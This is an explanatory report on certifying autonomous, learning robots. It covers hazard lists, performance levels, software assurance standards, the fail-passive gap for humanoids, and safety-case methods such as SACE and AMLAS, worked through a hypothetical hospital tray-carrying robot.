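# Evidence for certifying autonomous robots that learn

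## How are robots certified today?

Certification is a formal decision, usually by an independent body, that a product meets stated requirements. For robots, these requirements mostly concern safety. The machine must not crush, strike, burn or electrocute people near it. Robot certification developed around factory arms that repeat programmed motions, often behind a fence. Manufacturers check these arms against a list of known hazards and keep records to show that they designed and built the control system carefully.

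Many newer robots run on a learned policy, a program that is trained on data, rather than given handwritten rules, to turn a robot's observations into actions. As an invented example, a ward robot with a wheeled base and one arm carries medicine trays past patients in a hospital. Its policy takes in camera images and spoken requests and outputs movements. Engineers call large policies of this type vision-language-action models. Suppose the hospital wants fewer than one dangerous failure (one that could hurt someone) per million hours of operation. A single robot running day and night would need 114 years to run that long, and a fleet of a hundred would need about fourteen months.

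### Who decides what

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives definitions that help distinguish the parties involved. Regulations are the rules and laws that an authority sets so that people design and operate systems safely. Certification is an independent body's finding that a system complies with regulations, which Fisher and colleagues class as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. Standards are documents, usually written by a panel of experts, that guide people in proving compliance.

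In the European Union, most robots fall under the Machinery Directive, which a new Machinery Regulation will replace in January 2027. The directive sets broad safety requirements and leaves the detail to standards. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has formally listed for this purpose, the machine is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. For most machines, the manufacturer then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark without any outside check. Only certain listed categories require the involvement of a notified body, which is a test house designated by a government. National regulators check machines already on the market and can order dangerous ones withdrawn.

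Standards are voluntary in principle, but a company has little choice once a customer or a regulator asks for certification, according to Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American trade association A3. Her comments appear in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, a February 2026 report on humanoid robots.

One recently certified robot is the MR-1, a fast industrial arm built by Mantis Robotics that senses nearby objects and adjusts its speed so that it can work without a fence (Mantis Robotics, 2026). SGS Fimko, a Finnish test house, certified it to ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, and to ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. Mantis counts 47 safety functions in the arm. These are parts of the control system, such as an emergency stop, that each reduce a particular risk.

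Humanoid robots have begun to receive certificates too. The German test house TÜV Rheinland certified AGIBOT's A3 Ultra for electrical, mechanical and functional safety, and under the EU's rules for radio equipment, according to China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026). Functional safety means that the protective parts of the control system work when needed, which is narrower than requiring the robot to choose sensible actions.

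### The hazard list

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm or a falling robot. ISO 12100, which applies to all machinery, gives the general procedure for dealing with hazards. Engineers first set the machine's limits, which cover who will use it, where, for what and for how long. For a robot, these limits amount to its operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks it is approved for. Engineers then identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each from the severity and probability of the harm, and judge whether that risk is tolerable.

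If a risk is not acceptable, the robot's designers must reduce it in a set order. They remove the hazard by changing the design if they can, add safeguards if they cannot, and use warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. For example, if a ward robot's arm could trap a patient's fingers, its designers should first try to widen the gap between the joints, then consider a sensor that halts the arm, and use a warning label last. They then assess the risk again, because a safeguard can create new hazards.

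More specific standards give engineers a starting point. The nearest one for the ward robot is ISO 13482, whose first edition is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014). It covers personal care robots outside medicine and takes precedence over the general standards where they differ. Its safety requirements fall under fifteen headings, including batteries, the robot's shape, electromagnetic interference, robot motion, navigation errors and people's lack of awareness of the robot. An annex of about eight pages lists the significant hazards. Another of the fifteen headings, "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", takes up about one page, compared with eight for robot motion.

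Not every hazard on the list applies to every robot. A manufacturer whose robot departs from the listed measures must do a risk assessment to decide what protection to use instead.

ISO is preparing a second edition of ISO 13482. The draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), widens the scope to service robots, drops the clauses on robots that carry people, and adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. For most hazards it follows the order of ISO 12100 (safe design, then safeguards, then information for users), and it adds a clause on checking that the measures work. The catalogue page for the new edition, ISO's *Robotics*, lists it as a final draft in the approval phase, although the test house Intertek has advertised a webinar, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, on the "updated EN ISO 13482:2026".

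Even choosing a standard takes some judgement. The draft excludes robots that are medical devices. The ward robot only moves trays, so its manufacturer could probably treat it as a service robot. If it also decided each patient's dose, medical device law would likely apply.

Assessors cannot ask for proof that a hazard analysis is complete, because no such proof exists. The University of York's *Identifying hazards*, a guide for people who assess autonomous systems, says the developer should instead show that the way the team compiled the list of hazards gives sufficient confidence in it. According to the guide, checklists and structured brainstorms are often enough in a closed environment where the robot takes over a well-understood task from a person.

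### An emergency stop in numbers

Only the control system can reduce some of the remaining risks, so the assessor needs to know how reliable it is. ISO 13849 grades each safety function with a performance level from a to e, where e is the strictest. Engineers find the level they need by asking whether the injury could be serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard often or for long, and whether they can usually get out of the way.

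A ward robot could knock over a frail patient and break their hip, and it passes patients all day, so the first two answers are yes. The required level is d if patients can normally step aside, and e for a patient who cannot leave the bed.

Each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour:

- Level d: at least 10⁻⁷ and less than 10⁻⁶
- Level e: less than 10⁻⁷ (the usual table prints a floor of 10⁻⁸, but no higher grade exists for anything better)

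The ward robot's target of one failure per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, is therefore at the upper limit of the failure-rate range for level d. This match is a coincidence, because the target covers the whole robot, while a performance level covers one safety function.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) report the figures for a conventional emergency stop, a reference design published by their employer, Siemens. The stop is a chain of three subsystems. The detection subsystem is the button and its connection to the controller. The evaluation subsystem is a safety-rated controller that registers the signal and triggers the stop. The reaction subsystem is a pair of contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the power to the motors.

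| Subsystem | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Detection | 0.906 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Sum | 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ |

Ding and colleagues give the total as 7.35 because of rounding. The evaluation figure is also a sum of 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor, 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module. The probabilities can be added because the stop fails if any part of the chain fails, and the chance of two parts failing in the same hour is negligible when the probabilities are this small.

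The total is about a fourteenth of the upper limit for level e. It corresponds to one dangerous failure in 136 million hours, or roughly 15,500 years. Such a stop would use up less than one per cent of the ward robot's allowance of 10⁻⁶.

To earn the grade, a circuit needs a low rate and must also meet ISO 13849's conditions on how engineers arrange its parts. The Siemens design has two contactors, so one can cut the power if the other sticks. Automatic checks catch at least 99 per cent of dangerous faults in the button circuit and in the contactors. The designers must also score at least 65 points on a checklist of measures against causes, such as heat or a voltage surge, that could disable both halves of a pair at once. Simpler circuits get lower grades. For example, a safety manual from Wieland Electric lists a single-channel emergency stop under level c.

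The calculation also depends on what happens when the power goes off. A machine's safe state is the condition it goes into when something is wrong, and for most machinery this is a standstill without power. A wheeled base can stand still without power, but a walking humanoid would fall over, so Ding and colleagues claim no performance level for stopping the humanoid in their own test cell.

Nor does a failure rate tell anyone how soon the robot stands still. Another standard, ISO 13855, treats that question for stops that a sensor triggers. The minimum distance between the sensor's boundary and the hazard is

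S = K × T + C

where K is a person's approach speed, T is the time from detection to standstill, and C is an allowance for how far a hand can get past the boundary before the sensor reacts. For a walking person K is 1.6 metres per second. If the ward robot needs half a second to stop, S is 0.8 metres plus C, and more if the robot is itself moving towards the person. The draft of ISO 13482 carries a footnote that bears directly on a hospital: whoever uses these figures must consider whether they fit the intended users, especially elderly people and children.

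### Why software gets a different test

All the rates in the table describe hardware. Contacts weld shut and transistors age, and manufacturers can count how often this happens across thousands of identical parts. The processor's rate of 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ doesn't include the chance of a programming mistake in the code it runs.

Software does not wear out. It fails because of design faults, which are present in every copy from the start and cause a failure when a particular input triggers them. Running the same program on a second processor does not protect against these faults, since both processors will make the same mistake at the same time.

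Testing can find such faults, but it is a poor way to measure how often the remaining ones cause failures. Civil aviation customarily limits failures that could destroy an aircraft to one per billion flight hours. Testing one machine for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years.

Standards committees therefore settled on indirect evidence. They prescribe how developers should work, with stricter rules where the possible harm is greater. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has four safety integrity levels, of which levels 2 and 3 correspond roughly to performance levels d and e. Developers must derive safety requirements from a hazard analysis, trace each requirement through the architecture, code and tests, and control every later change. The standard's tables list the techniques it recommends at each level and how strongly it recommends them. Tests that execute every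 statement in the program are "highly recommended" from level 2, and tests that take every branch from level 3. The assessor's independence also increases with the level, from a separate person at the lowest to a separate organisation at the highest.

DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, works on the same principle and makes the grading easy to see:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must cover |
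|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage of the code's structure |

An objective is a task that leaves a record, such as reviewing the requirements or checking that the code matches the design. Level A has the most demanding rule on tests, which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program stops a motor if someone presses a button or a scanner detects a person. Testers can meet the rule with three tests: one with neither condition true, one with only the button pressed, and one with only a person detected.

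Process evidence is the record of how a team specified, built, reviewed and tested a system. Its value depends on the inference that people who work this carefully leave few dangerous faults behind. That inference is plausible, and regulators have relied on it for decades, but there is no accepted formula for converting 71 completed objectives into a failure rate.

Behavioural evidence concerns what the finished robot does, regardless of how it was built. For the ward robot, a signed review of the training data is process evidence, and a count of collisions over ten thousand tray deliveries is behavioural evidence. The difference hardly matters for an emergency stop, because engineers can state its correct behaviour in one sentence and check the design against it line by line. They can't check a learned policy that way, and test houses have started to look for behavioural evidence. One of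 them, TÜV SÜD, has announced a partnership with QuantPi, a company that tests AI systems without needing access to their parameters or training data. Its method yields statistical limits on how a system behaves.

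## Why do hazard checklists and process rules fall short for learning robots?

Doubts about process evidence began with ordinary software, before learned policies. These doubts concerned the assumption behind graded software standards that stricter development rules lead to lower risk. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, asked how much evidence supported this assumption and discussed the alternative of judging the product itself.

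The integrity levels in such standards had also acquired two meanings. The SCSC Newsletter's *Software SILs* traces the levels to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which introduced the idea because engineers thought they could not assign probabilities to design faults. The levels were used, among other things, to label sets of development methods, and IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to them. A team that had followed the methods for a level could therefore seem to have achieved the corresponding failure rate, although nobody had measured it.

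### The record in ordinary software

The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found little data on how often software fails or which development methods work. It concluded that nobody should declare software dependable because of the method used to build it, and called claims of extreme dependability made on that basis "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible".

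Its most direct evidence is a comparison by Andy German and Gavin Mooney of aircraft systems certified to Level A and Level B of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. They found no discernible difference in the remaining errors, which included many serious safety-related defects. The main difference between the levels is that Level A requires tests to cover every condition within every decision. In a survey cited by the National Research Council, 59 per cent of respondents said that such tests rarely revealed errors, and 12 per cent said that they never did. The comparison covers only one group of systems, and the Level A software may have been harder to write. Still, if the extra rules made software much safer, one would expect the Level A systems to have fewer or less serious errors.

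Computer security offers a similar case. Windows 2000 went through an official security evaluation that cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after its release. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities, even though it had not yet been evaluated. Its developers had added practical steps, such as thinking through possible attacks and running tools that search the code for errors, and the National Research Council judged that these had worked. These steps are also part of a process, so the case is little evidence that process is useless. But in both of the steps named here, the developers examined the design or the code itself, while the official evaluators mainly read documents and test plans.

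The best counter-evidence comes from railway signalling. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short added up the service record of signalling equipment built to integrity level 4, the strictest, for which the standards give a rate of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ unsafe failures per hour. The equipment had run for about 7.1 × 10⁸ hours without a known accident. A single accident in that time would have meant a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

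Most unsafe failures don't lead to an accident, so that result may not be the success it appears to be. On British railways, trains passed about 500 red signals in potentially dangerous circumstances for every accident. Short therefore assumed 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, which gives a rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the range for level 2. Short then included a guess at the hours run by equipment missing from the count, which lowered the rate to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, on the edge of level 4.

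The signalling record is good and fits the view that careful process works, but after three decades of service it still provided too little evidence to confirm the number in the standard. The National Research Council accepted that aircraft software also had an excellent record, and thought the industry's safety culture was probably responsible for much of it.

Engineers can also write down the central rule of signalling in full: two trains must not receive conflicting routes. This advantage matters more for robots than the previous one.

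### Five principles on a hospital ward

Software standards differ in their details, but Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, found that they share four principles, plus one that governs how strictly to apply the others. They call this common core "4+1". Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, look for the gaps that developers must close before AI-based systems reach the integrity of conventional ones. The 4+1 principles are a convenient way to find those gaps for the ward robot.

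Under Principle 1, developers must define safety requirements that address the software's part in each hazard. Some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein, have registered one keystroke as several, so that a rate of 10 millilitres an hour became 100. Engineers who know about this failure can write a requirement against it in one sentence.

For the ward robot, engineers might start with the rule "keep the arm at least 30 centimetres from any patient". But some patients will take the tray from the robot, so the rule needs an exception for patients reaching for it. The engineers must then define reaching, distinguish it from a confused patient's grab at the arm, and decide whether a shape under a blanket counts as a foot. The nurse who used to carry the trays made these judgements without a written rule. Burton, Habli, Lawton and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call this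 problem the semantic gap, meaning that engineers lack the conditions that normally let them specify completely what a system should do.

Developers fill the gap with examples. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a shift from deduction to induction. Programmers used to write a system's rules, whereas machine learning derives them from data, so a specification now has to cover the data and the learning process as well. Ten thousand recorded tray deliveries contain a great deal of information about how nurses behave around patients, but nothing in the recordings marks which details mattered for safety.

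Under principle 2, developers must preserve the intent of a requirement when they break it down into more detailed ones. They can get this wrong in ordinary software too. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its designers had rightly required that certain braking devices never deploy in the air. The detailed design counted the aircraft as on the ground only if each main landing gear carried over 12 tons or, for one of the devices, if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side, with its weight on one gear, and the wheel there slid on the wet runway without reaching that speed. The software worked exactly as specified, so the devices did not deploy, and two of the 70 people on board died.

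Investigators could find that mistake because the designers had written down the steps between the requirement and the code. A learned policy has no such record. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and engineers cannot trace the rule about feet under blankets to a particular set of them.

The rules on test coverage also become meaningless. A neural network's program mostly multiplies and adds, and processing a single photograph runs nearly every line of it. A team could show the robot one picture of an empty corridor and truthfully report that its tests had executed almost every statement.

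The software must also satisfy its requirements, which is principle 3. NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander because the software shut down the descent engines too early. Testers had not adequately checked how the program handled brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. Better tests might have exposed the error, and a programmer could then have corrected it.

Developers of a learned policy know in advance that it will still make errors. Suppose the ward robot passes 20 patients an hour and fails to recognise one in a thousand. Over a million hours, it would miss 20,000 patients. The target is fewer than one dangerous failure in that time, so the robot could meet it only if fewer than one miss in 20,000 led to harm. Many misses would be harmless because the camera takes another picture a moment later, but a blanket that hides a foot in one picture will probably hide it in the next.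 The developers also have no faulty line of code to correct. They can retrain the network on more pictures of blankets, but this changes weights that other behaviour depends on, so they then have to look for new errors.

Principle 4 concerns hazardous behaviour that no requirement mentions. In 2005 the crew of a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur received false alerts while the autopilot behaved dangerously. One of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed four years earlier. A computer had correctly stopped using it, but lost that information when it restarted. When the backup accelerometer failed too, the computer started using the first one again.

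An analyst could have found this by asking what a restart erases. Analysts can ask similar questions about the ward robot's cameras and motors. But they have no list of design decisions to work through for the policy, so they may never think to ask whether it confuses a patterned gown with a curtain.

The "+1" principle is that confidence that the other four are met should match the software's contribution to risk. A failure of the Boeing 777's main flight computer can cause a loss of control, so its developers built it with triple redundancy and supplied mathematical proofs along with extensive tests. The ward robot's policy decides almost every movement, so it needs the strongest evidence of any part of the robot, but it has some of the weakest under each of the four principles.

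### Failures without a fault

The car industry met this problem early, because a driver-assistance system can cause a crash even when every part works. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that come from "functional insufficiencies". These are either insufficiencies of specification, where the developers failed to say what the system should do, or performance insufficiencies, where a component cannot do its job well enough.

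ISO 21448 doesn't apply to hospital robots, but its terms fit them well. If nobody required the ward robot to avoid a patient's drip tube, and it pulls the tube out, the specification was insufficient. If the developers did require this, but the cameras couldn't make out clear plastic against a white sheet, the performance was insufficient. No part broke in either case. Even a very reliable emergency stop helps only if somebody sees what is about to happen and presses the button.

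Such insufficiencies can stay hidden until a particular circumstance, called a triggering condition, exposes them. For example, Tesla's driver-assistance software has classified the moon as a yellow traffic light. Tambon and colleagues credit the standard with recognising that a system can work as its developers trained it to but not as they intended. They also point out that the standard sets no strict criteria for problems specific to machine learning, such as inputs unlike the training data.

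An obvious response is to make the hazard list longer. Suppose engineers describe every scene on the ward by 20 features, such as the lighting, the patient's posture, the bedding and the number of visitors, and allow five values for each. The number of different scenes is then

5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³

At one test per second, it would take about three million years to try them all.

Most failures probably don't depend on all 20 features at once, so engineers can often find them without testing every combination. If a failure depends on only two features, as few as 50 tests can cover every pair of values. The Warsaw accident came from such a pair, a banked touchdown and a very wet runway.

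But that shortcut depends on listing the right features, and no one would have listed the moon. A learned policy also responds to pixels rather than to the engineers' 20 features. Two scenes that match on all 20 features can differ in the folds of a sheet, and the policy may recognise the patient in only one of them. A test of one scene is therefore weaker evidence about the other than it would be for a program that used only the listed features.

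### When cutting the power is dangerous

All these gaps concern how the robot decides what to do. For many hazards on a wheeled robot, those decisions matter less if a reliable protective device can cut the power whatever the policy does. Ding and colleagues at Siemens have examined why this doesn't work for a walking robot.

They set up a work cell for the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robot walks between two stations along a conveyor, in a space of about 3 by 1.5 metres, and picks up and puts down a one-inch cube. The conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side by detecting anything that crosses its beams. If a person breaks the beams or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sends the robot a stop command over a wireless link designed for safety messages. The robot may resume only after someone clears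 the cause and confirms the restart.

Ding and colleagues built the chain outside the robot from certified components and used it partly to locate what established methods cannot assess. Engineers can use these methods to assess everything up to the point where the command leaves the controller, so anything they cannot assess must lie on the robot's side.

A conventional emergency stop ends with contactors cutting power to the motors. Standards call an immediate power cut Stop Category 0. Without power, the G1 would fall over, possibly onto the person the stop should protect, so the cell has no contactors. The robot instead receives a command to halt and stay balanced with its motors on. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this with Stop Category 1, in which the machine uses power to bring itself to a controlled stop.

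They call the resulting problem the fail-passive gap. A fail-passive machine becomes safe when it loses power and stays safe without further energy or computation. A humanoid is safe only while its balance controller keeps working. In the G1 cell, that controller is Unitree's own software, and nobody has established how often it fails or how it behaves when something goes wrong. The program that receives the stop command runs on the robot's ordinary onboard computer, which has no safety rating either.

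An abrupt halt can push such a robot over, so stopping faster is not always safer. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still, so the stopping time depends on when the command arrives.

| Stage of the stop | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Signal enters the safety controller | 4–10 ms |
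| Controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms measured, limit 192 ms |
| Robot's computer handles it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, using the slowest wireless time they measured. With the 192 milliseconds that the system allows before it treats the link as lost, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers 1.8 metres in the shorter time and 2.0 metres in the longer. Both distances exceed the short side of the cell, even without the allowance for a reaching hand and the robot's own movement. Most of the delay comes from the last row of the table, which engineers can measure but have no accepted way to certify.

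In the study's main physical test, the researchers broke the wireless link in four ways, such as switching off the access point or disconnecting an antenna, and ran three trials of each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of passing all twelve trials. Ding and colleagues left trials with intruding people and full measurements of stopping distance to a later study. Some of the same researchers have also helped train a monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely, although it gives a probability and no safety rating.

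### How much of this is due to learning?

The fail-passive gap exists mainly because the robot has legs. A robot with a hand-written balance controller would still fall without power, though engineers could review its code line by line. The accidents at Warsaw and on the flight from Perth involved no machine learning. Surprising behaviour can arise in any system where many sensors and programs interact in a changing environment. These examples weaken the claim that the old methods fail because robots now learn.

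Most learned policies do not change while they work. Developers usually train a network in the laboratory, test it and then freeze its weights. After that, the same image and instruction produce the same movement. Some policies use random numbers to generate movements, but engineers can keep those numbers the same from run to run. An assessor can therefore treat a frozen policy as a definite product with a version number, like any other program.

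Engineers can reproduce a failure and study it, but this is less useful for predicting the next one. A camera on a ward never takes exactly the same picture twice, and a tiny change in a picture can cause a large change in what a network does, so a robot that passes a test in one scene may fail in another that looks almost the same.

Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, attribute the uncertainty about automated driving to vehicles doing more by themselves in open surroundings and using AI to do it. This seems the better explanation for robots too. Open surroundings make it impossible to write a complete specification, and a learned program has no written steps to check against whatever specification exists. If this is right, a small network that regulates motor current should be fairly easy to certify, because engineers can state what the current ought to be. A robot with handwritten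 rules for moving among patients would still be hard to certify.

### Which parts of the old methods survive

A learned policy runs inside a lot of ordinary software, where process rules still catch faults. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) cites a case in which a "Not a Number" error, which results from an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero, caused uncontrolled acceleration. Code reviews and routine tests can find such errors, and a simple check can stop an invalid value from reaching the motors.

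The hazard list is also still necessary. The ward robot's battery can burn and its joints can trap fingers, whether or not its policy was learned from data. *The Safety of Autonomy* argues that established principles, such as searching for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems, although engineers must add to or revise existing methods.

Independent protection may be the most useful practice to keep. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a computerised system to protect its reactor and a second, hard-wired one. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the two are unlikely to fail in the same way, so the case for safety doesn't have to depend entirely on evidence about the computerised system. The National Research Council similarly advised developers to make each critical property depend on one or a few small components, because strong evidence is practical only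 for components of that size.

For the ward robot, such a component could be a laser scanner near the floor that brakes the wheels when anything comes too close, regardless of what the policy commands. Assessors can give that function a performance level by the usual method. But it protects only against dangers that the scanner can detect and that stopping the wheels can prevent. It can't detect that the arm is about to catch a drip tube or that the tray is going to the wrong bed.

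For those dangers, assessors need evidence about the policy itself, but they still need process records. If a team tests one version of the policy and the hospital installs another, the test results may not apply to the installed version, so someone has to document that the weights are the same. The National Research Council wanted such records to support an explicit claim. Developers would state which properties the system has, in what surroundings and preferably with what numerical reliability, and give evidence that an independent assessor could examine.

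## Can a reasoned safety argument replace the checklist?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. When a manufacturer follows a checklist, the committee that wrote the list has already decided which measures are enough. A manufacturer that writes a safety case has to explain why its own measures are enough, and an assessor looks for flaws in the explanation.

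A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the base stops before it touches anyone". Evidence is a record that helps show whether the claim is true, such as a table of measured stopping distances. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this case, it is that the robot stops in less distance than the range at which its scanner detects people. An assumption is a claim that the writers take as given, such as that the floor is dry, since wheels slip on a wet one.

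Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals, and circles hold evidence. Parallelograms show how the writers split a claim into smaller ones. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. A diamond under a claim means its support is unfinished. A small black square marks an assurance claim point, where the writers must give a separate argument for trusting that step.

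### A small safety case for the ward robot

The top claim is that the ward robot is acceptably safe on this ward. The claim's context limits the robot to carrying trays on one named ward and defines "acceptably safe" as fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The writers then support this claim by addressing the ways the robot could hurt someone.

| First level | Second level | Evidence |
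|---|---|---|
| G1. The robot does not injure people by contact | G1.1. The base stops before it hits anyone | Performance-level calculation for scanner and brakes; measured stopping distances |
| | G1.2. The arm keeps clear of patients who are not reaching for the tray | Video log of 10,000 trial deliveries |
| G2. Patients get the right medicine | G2.1. The robot releases a tray only if the patient's wristband matches | Code review and test report for the wristband check |
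| | G2.2. The robot refuses spoken requests to skip the check | Results for 500 improper requests |
| G3. The robot stays safe if it leaves its operating domain | G3.1. It detects that it has left | Report on tests at the ward's boundary |
| | G3.2. It then parks without blocking a door or bed | Records of evacuation drills |

The top claim depends on every branch, so strong evidence for one can't make up for weak evidence for another. Raising the scanner's performance level from d to e would not strengthen the evidence for the arm.

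The weakest step in the argument is from the video log to G1.2. If a delivery takes 15 minutes, the log covers 2,500 hours, or 1/400 of the million hours in the target. The patients had agreed to take part, so the trial probably included few who were badly confused. Someone also had to judge from the video who was reaching for the tray.

The first step of the argument has a less obvious gap. The three branches are sufficient only if they cover every important way of hurting someone, and they omit battery fires. Working through the hazard list in ISO 13482 would have revealed this, because batteries have their own heading there. A safety argument can be logically valid and still omit a hazard that a checklist would have caught.

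### Building the argument for a whole robot

The University of York has published a method meant to make such omissions less likely. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages. Each stage ends with a pattern, a ready-made piece of argument with blanks for a particular robot's details.

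In stage 1, engineers define what the robot does by itself, its operating domain and the scenarios it may meet there. The level of detail matters a lot. For a robot that delivers parcels in an office, "wall" is too coarse a description, because a laser sensor may not detect a translucent wall. But too much detail brings back the problem of endless combinations.

Stage 2 turns the scenarios into a list of hazardous ones. Engineers go through each scenario, find the points where the robot must choose, and combine the real situation with what the robot has detected and what it could do next. Hawkins and colleagues work through the case of an office robot with an object in its path:

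| Object there? | Robot has detected it? | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Go round it | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

The fourth row is important for a hospital, where a robot that stops in a doorway could delay a team running to a cardiac arrest. The analysis should also include false detections, because a self-driving car that brakes for a cyclist who isn't there may be hit from behind.

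The final description of a hazardous scenario leaves out what the robot had detected, because a wrong detection is only a possible cause. This suits a learned policy, since engineers usually can't read off what it has detected. But the policy outputs movements continuously, with no marked points of decision, so the engineers have to judge which moments count as choices.

Stage 3 produces a "safe operating concept", which sets requirements for the robot's visible behaviour and can include a smaller operating domain for use after a fault. For example, a shuttle bus that loses its long-range sensors might carry its passengers to a safe place at low speed. The concept also defines how safe is safe enough, but SACE does not supply that definition. No standard won a majority when the UK Law Commission asked the public to choose among three for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful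 driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver.

Engineers repeat stages 4 to 6 at each level of the design, from the whole robot down to its parts. They first break the safety requirements into more detailed ones and must justify that these preserve the original intent, which is difficult because of the semantic gap. They then design the parts, with backups that differ from each other. Finally, they apply guidewords to each part's output to look for dangerous failures that the design itself introduces. For the ward robot's camera, "part of" might suggest a failure in which it detects a patient's body but not an outstretched arm. York adds the guidewords "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" for autonomous systems.

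Stage 7 covers what happens outside the operating domain. A farm robot approved for rain but not snow may be unable to tell when sleet has become snow. A robot could hand control to a person, but drivers taking over from an automated car have needed about 35 seconds to steer steadily. A nurse taking over a hospital robot from the other end of the ward would probably be no faster.

In stage 8, engineers use tests, simulation or mathematical proof to gather evidence that the robot meets its requirements. They must also justify that evidence, for instance by explaining why a simulator is enough like the ward.

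Hawkins and colleagues intend SACE to run alongside a conventional safety process, not to replace the hazard list. They assume that process deals with hazards unrelated to autonomy, which would include the missing battery fire. SACE also ends when the robot goes into service, so somebody else must keep the safety case up to date during use.

### The learned parts

SACE handles machine-learning components with a companion method, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method has six stages, which can be illustrated with one of its examples, a car that must detect pedestrians at a crossing.

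1. **Scope.** Engineers decide what the car needs from the component. At 50 metres from the crossing, it must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions.
2. **Requirements.** They translate this into something measurable. The detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and the box may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would fit.
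3. **Data.** They specify data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and then check that they have it.
4. **Learning.** They train candidate models, test them on data kept out of training, and log the reasons for each important choice.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the car, test the two together and plan for its remaining errors.

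Many problems start in Stage 3. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data was 93.6 per cent male, although hospitals would use it for women too. Complete coverage is also hard to achieve. A system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction has 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations to cover. Engineers usually can't get data for every combination, but they can identify the missing ones and explain why the gaps are tolerable.

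The verification team collects difficult but realistic cases to break the model. Stage 5 keeps these cases secret from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass them without fixing the general weakness they expose.

Stage 6 shows how much can depend on one assumption. Suppose the detector is right in 80 per cent of images and the car acts on the majority result from five images. The majority is right 94 per cent of the time if errors in different images are independent, but only 80 per cent of the time if any obstruction that spoils one image spoils all five. A safety case that uses the higher figure therefore needs evidence that the errors are independent.

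AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn offline from labelled examples, especially classifiers. It fits the ward robot's policy less well because the policy turns images and words directly into movements, so there may be no bounding box around the patient whose accuracy engineers can measure. Engineers can still set requirements for the movements, such as the arm's distance from the patient, but they must then again decide which patients are reaching for the tray.

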